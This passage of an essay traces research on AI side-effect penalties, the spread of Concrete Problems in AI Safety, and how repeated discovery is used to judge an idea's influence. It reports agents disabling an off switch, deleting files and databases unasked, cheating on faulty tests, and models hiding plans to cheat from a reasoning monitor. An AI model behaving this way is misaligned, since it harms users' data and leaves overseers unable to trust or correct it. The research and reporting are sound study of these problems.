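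One test environment is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised distance from the starting state, using either of their two preferred distance measures, the agent took the sushi away, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Switching to the passive baseline fixed this version of the cup problem.

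The passive baseline failed in another environment, where a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as the agent's impact. With most of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to smash. Krakovna and colleagues called this offsetting. The remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, rather than with having done nothing from the start. The agent is then penalized only once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it.

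The distance measure needed work too. Earlier research on safe exploration had often asked whether the agent could get back to where it started. Used as a penalty, this gives the maximum for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to a state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there and falls the longer it takes to get there. The sum runs over all |S| states, so d is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. On a scale where 1 is the best possible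 behaviour and 0 is the unsafe path, the old measure scored 0 on the box problem and relative reachability scored close to 1.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each penalty and each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. Someone designing a household robot would have no hidden score for choosing β. The measure also compares every pair of states, which the researchers acknowledged was not feasible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

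### From states to goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under extra goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by a weight λ, which corresponds to β, and subtracts it from the task reward. The extra goals can be unrelated to what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough. They reasoned that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to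 pursue the right one.

The method passed tests in all five gridworlds, while relative reachability passed three and an agent with no penalty passed two. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to better design choices. They expected relative reachability to pass all five too if it used the same baseline and penalised gains in ability as well as losses.

One of the five tests involved an off switch. The ordinary agent disabled it to reach its goal. The agent with the new penalty left it alone. If that agent did nothing, it would be switched off and could then pursue almost nothing, so disabling the switch would count as a very large change. Omohundro's prediction about off switches, which the 2016 list had left out, became a test for side effects three years later. The successful agent had a perfect model of its tiny world, and a version that had to learn without a model failed this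 test.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, an environment with billions of states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. It is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and an agent can wreck a pattern just by walking up to it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said the existing measures needed more research before anyone could use them in environments like this.

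Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, addressed this challenge with a single extra goal, which the system derived from random exploration. They compared their penalised agent with an otherwise similar agent that had no penalty. On the task used to tune the method, the penalised agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects. On a more crowded version it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward, and on a task that involved removing cells it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. The best result came in the most chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random and the penalised agent earned 111 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with 39 per cent of the side effects.

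They also tested a penalty on distance from the starting state, an approach Amodei and colleagues had called very naive. In two of the tasks where little changed by itself, it prevented more damage than the newer method, though it earned less reward. In the chaotic task, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. The 2016 paper's warning held only where the world changes without the agent.

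In a further experiment, each episode took place in a new, randomly generated level, and the penalised agent still caused fewer side effects than the ordinary one. This was close to the experiment Amodei and colleagues had proposed four years earlier, with living cells in place of vases. Turner and colleagues also found that the agent stopped moving if they raised the penalty far enough.

### Who did the work and where it stalled

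Many of these researchers were already interested in the subject before the 2016 paper. Krakovna, Orseau and Shane Legg had all commented on a draft of it, and all three co-wrote both DeepMind papers. Leike and colleagues chose their problems with very powerful future agents in mind, and developed one of their other environments with people at MIRI. Krakovna and colleagues thanked Armstrong for helpful conversations. Turner's 2019 work had support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two organisations set up because of concerns about advanced AI. These were machine learning researchers doing machine learning experiments, so their work counts as uptake. But it looks more like people who were already worried getting something they could run and publish than like an indifferent field being persuaded.

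*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the problems that remained unsolved. One is that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent whose impact is measured against this baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car is wrecked in the baseline.

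Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase. The one-step baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, but doesn't reduce the penalty when it closes the door. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline allowed desirable offsetting without also allowing the harmful kind. The measures also couldn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless or welcome ones unless someone supplied a notion of value, and the penalty was meant to make much of that work unnecessary.

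They also discussed chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow and almost any action leads to a future very different from the baseline. In such environments, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one allows serious damage, and one of their examples was a hurricane. Nine years after the exchange about Florida, the field understood baselines and distance measures much better but still had no general answer to the commenter's objection.

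### Side effects in 2025 and 2026

The agents that now break things, as the robot does in the vase example, are mostly language models with access to a computer. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of such agents on business software, GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud service. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for an agent that completes its task but does damage along the way, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user sees that the task is done and may not check for damage.

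According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which traces the concern back to relative reachability, researchers on language-model agents have mostly raised it when evaluating finished models. That may be partly because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people do not want deleted, so a general measure of change is less useful.

Researchers still test side-effect penalties. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. An explicit side-effect penalty cut the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, a milder form of the problem seen in SafeLife, where an agent stopped moving. This penalty targets a harm that the researchers had chosen in advance,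 whereas the goal in Armstrong's work and the 2016 paper was a penalty that would work without a list of specific harms.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is a more direct descendant, adapting attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and automatically adjusts the weight of the penalty as mistakes are reported. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misbehaving. No one has to guess λ in advance, which had been a weakness of the whole approach, but someone or something has to report each mistake.

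Companies that sell these systems have also taken up the concern. In its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit harm from errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the point for agents that must fill in missing details themselves. OpenAI's (2025) safety report for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex has a section on avoiding actions that destroy data, and OpenAI used the same heading under safety training for GPT-5.3-Codex.

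*The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post from July 2026, collected reports of continued damage from users of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One user lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests without being asked. In every reported deletion, the user had given the model full access to their machine, with no sandbox to limit what it could touch. A handful of complaints can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that users should protect their files by restricting the model's access, an old engineering precaution that didn't come from Armstrong's work.

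No developer appears to have described training a deployed model with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. The rules and the safety training could owe something to the research, but a company whose product deletes customers' files would want to prevent that regardless of what was published in 2016. The translation deserves credit for a series of experiments that found faults in specific penalties, since Armstrong's post had not led to such experiments in four years. Crediting it with making AI systems safer would require evidence that some system in use does less damage because of those experiments, and so far there is very little.

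## Whether machine learning researchers took up the recast problems

Most of the people who ran the side-effect experiments already cared about AI safety. It is harder to tell whether other machine learning researchers took up any of the five problems. Citations are the easiest thing to count, but a paper can cite *Concrete Problems* without working on any of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites it once beside a general remark that aligning AI agents matters, and again for the definition of reward hacking, on which all 17 of the study's experiments depend. A citation index would count this study the same as a paper that made only the general remark. It would also count Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which cites the original paper mainly to show what it lacks.

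Experiments, jobs, grants and conference papers are better evidence, since each costs somebody time or money.

### The first year

The earliest approval came from people close to the authors. In *Concrete AI safety problems*, published on 21 June 2016, OpenAI called the problems "very practical" and said it had already seen people build some of them into OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. John Schulman, one of the authors, worked at OpenAI, and Amodei joined a few weeks later.

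The next day, Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, and as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. By posting this, he signalled to researchers that money might be available for this work, which could well have changed what some of them did, but his post is nearly worthless as evidence of what the field thought of the paper.

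Safety jobs were slow to follow. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. He said three or four people were doing technical safety work, out of a staff of about 55. DeepMind also had a safety team. But both members of OpenAI's team had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the team at that stage is mostly evidence that two authors were continuing their own agenda.

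His account of his colleagues is more informative. He said most people at OpenAI thought the issues deserved attention, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. He had tried to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and a follow-up paper on learning from human preferences. Some colleagues told him they now saw how to do safety work. Others replied that this was just machine learning, and that they didn't see how it connected to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). *Concrete Problems* should have been more persuasive at OpenAI than elsewhere, and it did persuade some researchers there.

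OpenAI also ran some of the first follow-up experiments. In one, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and drove in circles there without finishing the race. Amodei used the example to show that a harmless-looking reward can produce unexpected behaviour. It was also a better example than the cleaning robot, because the agent was real and the game's own programmers had written the reward.

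A more ambitious plan, to study distributional shift, went less well because the software did not work well enough. Amodei hoped to use Universe, an OpenAI platform that let agents play thousands of browser games, to train an agent on one racing game and then watch how it misbehaved in another. But the way Universe connected to the games left its many parallel processes out of step with one another, which made it very hard to combine with machine learning. By the time of the interview, OpenAI was already moving away from it.

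### What the paper counts show

Two literature surveys found that publications grew at about the time the problems were recast. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports an increase from 2016 onwards and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase from 2015, which is too early for a paper from June 2016 to have caused it.

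A more recent count covers papers accepted at the field's main conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model classified all 55,794 from their titles and abstracts. For 2019, three years after *Concrete Problems*, it counted 9 safety papers out of 2,701, or 0.3 per cent. The share was still only 1 per cent in 2022, then rose to 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026.

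These figures understate the early work on the five problems. The count has a separate category for reliability, which probably took in most papers on distributional shift, and it leaves out workshops and preprints, where a lot of safety research appears. Even so, if *Concrete Problems* had quickly won over mainstream researchers, the three conferences should have had more than nine papers on reward hacking, side effects and oversight in 2019. Most of the growth came after 2022, by which time much else had changed in AI.

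In the same count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 did. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to reverse the trend. Most people who now publish safety research at these conferences have no visible connection to the organisations that promoted it.

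Some of the apparent outsiders who took up these problems may already have belonged to the AI safety community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how a community concerned with existential risk sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its opening example is a computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and later takes a job building language models. If that student later published at ICML, the paper might mention no safety organisation. A count of papers therefore cannot show whether a field gained safety researchers because its members changed their minds or because people who already agreed joined it.

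### Five problems with different fates

The conference count divides its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects. Only one of these, scalable oversight, shares its name with a problem from the 2016 list, and it has 164 papers. The largest subject, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Concrete Problems* mentioned transparency only among related efforts, so much of the field's later growth was in work that the paper did not propose.

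Work on side effects stayed within a fairly small group and ran into the difficulties with baselines that Lindner and colleagues described in 2021. There are far more papers on safe exploration and distributional shift, but it's hard to credit many of them to *Concrete Problems*. *AI Safety for Everyone* found "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" among the most distinctive words in the safety literature, and took them as a sign of how much of it concerns safe reinforcement learning, which already had its own reviews before 2016. The influence of *Concrete Problems* on distributional shift research is even harder to trace, because statisticians were studying the problem well before then. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, searched a map of scientific papers for work on robustness, interpretability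 and reward learning, but those categories are too broad to show how any one of the five problems fared.

Machine learning researchers took up reward hacking more than any of the other recast problems. In 2026 alone, they published a method for catching it (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*), a study of what comes before it in training (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*) and a survey of it in large models (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Another paper, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reused DeepMind's gridworlds with language models as the agents.

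The term has spread as far as Harvard Business School, where Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass every test only by writing code to fit the error, which its instructions forbade. Working alone, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of all members' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

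Rejecting cheats often failed to prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

In 2016, "reward hacking" referred to a problem with the formula that a system is trained to maximise. Vaid's agents had finished training, so they weren't learning from their scores, and they were breaking a rule given in plain English. The old definition still more or less fits, because the agents scored well in a way that nobody intended. But Vaid explains the result with social psychology, in particular research on how people follow what others in a group do, which *Concrete Problems* never mentions.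 Vaid works at a business school and has used the term in a new way, so the people who introduced it no longer control how it is used.

This is good evidence that the vocabulary caught on, but weaker evidence that the paper caused the work. Programmers now see coding agents cheat on tests, and they would have needed a word for it even without the paper.

### A small test of form

If translation works by changing the form of an idea, machine learning researchers should respond better to the same concern when it comes in their own style. Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closest to testing this in a pilot study published in December 2022. They showed introductory material on AI safety to 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had papers at the three big conferences in 2021. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative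 they found it.

A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, came first overall. A recorded talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by Schulman and by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, ranked lowest, with Carlsmith's last. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists, whose movement is behind much of the funding for AI safety, tended to like Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces.

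In their written comments, readers commonly wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and several asked for writing that was "realistic" and not "speculative". The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues fits these preferences.

The study can't separate the effects of form and content, because the pieces made different claims. Steinhardt's series mostly argues that AI systems change in kind as they grow, and it discusses the risks only in part of the last of its four posts. A reader could enjoy nearly all of it without encountering the argument that Carlsmith makes at length. Gates's talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout, yet it still came joint second. It largely covered what machine learning researchers had said about the subject, so it may have been well received because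 it answered their objections. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and had yet to pay them, though Gates thought they had criticised freely.

The authors' reputations are another difficulty. One commenter on the study suggested repeating it with the names swapped, so that a well-known machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's article. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be time and money to test it. *Concrete Problems* listed Google Brain and OpenAI on its first page, and nobody knows how the same text would have been received without those affiliations.

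Researchers may also like a text without going on to work on the problem it describes. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the field existed. A proper test would give researchers the same argument in two forms, under the same name, and check a year later what they were working on. Gates and Burns collected one round of ratings from 28 people, which was a reasonable pilot for such a study.

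### What researchers recognised in 2025

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew various terms. The table gives the percentage who knew at least a little about each term, beyond having heard the name.

| Term | Academics | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 70 | 67 |
| Scalable oversight | 37 | 42 |
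| Instrumental convergence | 30 | 37 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 20 | 23 |
| Markov random fields | 56 | 59 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 74 | 57 |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning courses. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Instrumental convergence is the modern name for what Omohundro called basic AI drives.

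Scalable oversight was on the 2016 list and instrumental convergence was not. If translation had made ideas widely known, far more people should have recognised scalable oversight than instrumental convergence. The difference is 5 percentage points, or about six people in this sample.

The survey may understate how many researchers were working on these problems. Someone who trains language models on human ratings is working on a form of the oversight problem, whether or not they know the term. The survey also left out reward hacking, which more respondents would probably have recognised. But familiarity across the field may well have been lower than the survey found. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. Some respondents were safety researchers from the fellowship that supported the survey.

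The survey's abstract makes the gap look larger than it was by stating that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the results, that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Roughly another 16 per cent knew a little about it, which brings the total to the 37 per cent in the table.

Field found that people who knew the safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. In a small experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an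 ordinary news article for comparison. None clearly shifted their opinions, which counts against the idea that information changes minds.

### Whether the field accepted it because it left out the alarming part

Some people who worry about advanced AI suspect that the recast problems were acceptable to researchers only because the recasting had removed what they objected to. One commenter drew this conclusion from the results of Gates and Burns's study, writing that researchers seemed to like safety arguments that barely covered safety concerns, so the problem was more the content than the presentation.

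Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence, and acceptance of the problems they described did not extend to the people who had first raised them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Of Field's respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

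In the interview with Wiblin, Amodei replied that nobody can do experiments on AGI because nobody can build one, so the research should not be specific to AGI. He preferred to start with existing systems and update the techniques as those systems improved. He also told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, though he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this likely by default. That is a good answer to anyone who accuses the paper of hiding its authors' opinions. It doesn't show that researchers who took up the problems came to share those opinions, but Amodei did not need them to, since he wanted the work to be useful as ordinary machine learning in any case.

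A second reply is that the milder version can lead people to the stronger one. In the discussion of Gates and Burns's study, one commenter argued that researchers who start thinking about nearby topics may become more receptive to the arguments about existential risk, or even reinvent them. Another found this alarming, because such a method of persuasion would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first commenter answered that drawing people's attention to a topic, unlike pushing them towards a conclusion, leaves them free to discover that you were wrong.

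Research on reward hacking gives this second reply some support. Vaid summarises several studies which found that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks may go on to cheat on unrelated ones. In another study, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that could spot a model's plans to cheat by reading its written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so. A system that hides its intentions from its supervisors is much closer to Bostrom's subject than a robot that closes its eyes. Researchers reached this subject by studying faulty tests and badly chosen rewards, without first having to accept anything about superintelligence. It took them about nine years, which is slow if the milder version was meant to prepare people for the stronger one.

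The translation also has to continue. According to Transformer, alignment is now very popular among students, and applications to one leading training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Yet many safety researchers publish on their own forums instead of at machine learning conferences. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons they gave him, including "We don't know how to write ML papers." Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Some of the newest safety ideas may therefore be about as hard for outsiders to find as Armstrong's post was in 2012.

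### What the recast problems missed in practice

Raji and Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, objected to a different omission. They wrote their paper for a 2020 workshop and posted it as a preprint in 2024, so they were testing the 2016 list against technology from the years just after it appeared. They looked for real failures that fitted the descriptions of three of the five problems.

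For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, which companies test and improve on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not recognised her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. Safety researchers already called situations like this "absent supervision", and DeepMind had built a gridworld for it. Uber, however, already had a system for reviewing how operators behaved on the road, which managers rarely used. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

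The board reached similar findings on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot system, the kind of control that research on interruptible agents tries to preserve. But he had come to rely on the system and did not intervene.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. *Concrete Problems* assumes that designers want to avoid such harm. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a company may knowingly accept a side effect because the harm falls on someone with less power. They also included harms that occur before a system does anything, such as harm to poorly paid workers who label disturbing images for its training data.

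For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe used the example of a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they used medical guidelines and published studies instead. The advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe also say that Watson could not adapt to a new drug that regulators had approved after trials in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They say this led to the project's closure, but that claim is doubtful because they date the drug to 2018 and the article they cite for the closure is from 2017.

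They concluded that the vocabulary covers a range of real problems but leaves out mistakes in everyday engineering, the people a system affects, and the organisations that run it. Part of this criticism is about scope, since *Concrete Problems* had set privacy and fairness aside as separate subjects. Three hand-picked problems also can't show how often the list fails. The Uber case is harder to dismiss, because it concerns just the kind of accident the paper set out to prevent. Amodei and colleagues sorted failures by where the designer went wrong, which gave machine learning researchers problems they could work on by themselves, but an algorithm for absent supervision would not have made Uber's managers check on their drivers.

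## How repeated discovery is used to judge whether an idea mattered

People often use the rediscovery test, which judges how much an idea's author mattered by how soon someone else would have had the idea. More than one person came up with calculus, the theory of evolution and the telephone at about the same time, so it is unclear how much any one of them mattered. The influence of *Concrete Problems* is unclear for a similar reason, since the machine learning researchers who took up reward hacking might have done so a year or two later without it.

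### The test and its appeal

Anyone applying the test looks for other people who reached the idea independently, estimates how many years after the original discovery the first of them did so, and credits the original author with that gap. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time, so by this reckoning the world would have had the telephone almost as soon without Bell. The gap measures counterfactual credit, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contribution.

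Wentworth (2024) argued on LessWrong, in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, that a discovery probably didn't change much if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. He concluded that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One of his candidates was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

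This test is sound advice for choosing what to work on, because someone will usually change more by picking a problem nobody has noticed than one that ten groups are racing to solve. It also corrects for fame. A reply to Wentworth quoted Einstein's own view that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", given what Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already done. On that evidence, Einstein would lose most of the credit for one of his best-known ideas.

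Applying the test takes judgement, though. John von Neumann worked out Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem independently, but only after hearing about the first from Gödel, so his work isn't evidence that anyone else was close to the first. The gap between discoveries can also depend on which date is used. Thomas Bayes developed his theorem in the 1740s, and it was published in 1763, after his death. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace apparently reached it without knowing of Bayes's work. That is a gap of about 30 years from when Bayes had the idea, or 11 from its publication.

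Even a short gap between a discovery and its rediscovery may matter a lot. Another of Wentworth's readers imagined a world in which important discoveries have to come in a fixed order. Making one a year early would then bring every later one forward by a year.

### Lists of repeated discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

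Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", where a multiple is a discovery that several people make separately. He thought the discoveries that needed a special explanation were those made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them. The hypothesis was hardly new, and Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing out multiples for a century and a half.

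The words "in principle" make the hypothesis very hard to refute with a list of one-off discoveries. If only one person made a discovery, Merton could answer that others would have made it too if they hadn't read about it first, and he may well have been right.

Merton's own list had 264 multiples, and a later one by Dean Simonton had 1,434, after a decade of searching by hand. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find multiples by computer instead. They used a measure called the disruption index:

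D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score suggests that a paper has replaced its sources. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and counted papers as multiples if they had replaced the same main source. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Gödel's results in the 1930s. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples, and that a few sources have far more such successors than chance would produce.

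The count is open to doubt, partly because two papers can replace the same source without making the same discovery. They also credit the double helix separately to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's work before they finished their model, so the two pairs were not independent.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) showed that the index also works badly on simultaneous discoveries. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, every later author who cites both seems to be citing a paper along with its source. That single citation can move the score from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. The ten papers on which the index differed most from Kim and colleagues' own measure all involved either simultaneous discoveries or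 one discovery spread over two papers. Li and colleagues may therefore have missed some real multiples as well as counting some false ones.

### How often it happens

Even a long list of discoveries made independently more than once doesn't show how many others were made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* makes this point and reviews studies that tried to measure how often independent discovery happens.

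In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy puts the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent, assuming respondents were on average halfway through theirs.

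Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit each finished model of a protein in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish it. The deposits show when two teams were working on the same protein at once, which happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

Painter and co-workers looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 terms that stayed in use, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery was nearer 2 or 3 per cent, because some of the papers that shared a term might have had the same author. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field, so this study comes closest of all these to measuring how often two people make the same translation.

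The rate for patents is much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, so it had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014. Even if all of them were genuine repeats, they would be only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its first discoverer had not. If the chance of this is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after *n* years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/p years.

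| Yearly chance that someone else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent | 1,000 years |
| 1 per cent | 82 per cent | 100 years |
| 2 per cent | 67 per cent | 50 years |
| 3 per cent | 54 per cent | 33 years |
| 10 per cent | 12 per cent | 10 years |

If a project takes one year, the surveys of scientists imply a 2 or 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will produce the same result. If it takes two years, the yearly chance is about half that. Either way, an ordinary paper that nobody wrote when it was first possible would probably still be unwritten 20 years later. This is surprising if your main example of repeated discovery is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently.

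Important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what researchers could have known before they started. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests, purely as an illustration, that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year.

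If people can tell in advance that an idea will be important, several teams will probably be pursuing it. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery, because so few people are looking for them that one person giving up can delay the discovery for a very long time.

His calculation also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. That is doubtful for an idea like reward hacking, which became easier to notice as agents got better at exploiting their rewards. Counting later rediscoveries directly would avoid this assumption, but people who might have rediscovered something usually read about it first. Clancy uses rejected patent applications to estimate that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade, though he hesitates to put much weight on the figure.

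After the First World War began in 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to scientists on the other side fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' subjects grew steadily further apart until the war ended. If most discoveries had been about to happen anyway, their subjects should have stayed closer together.

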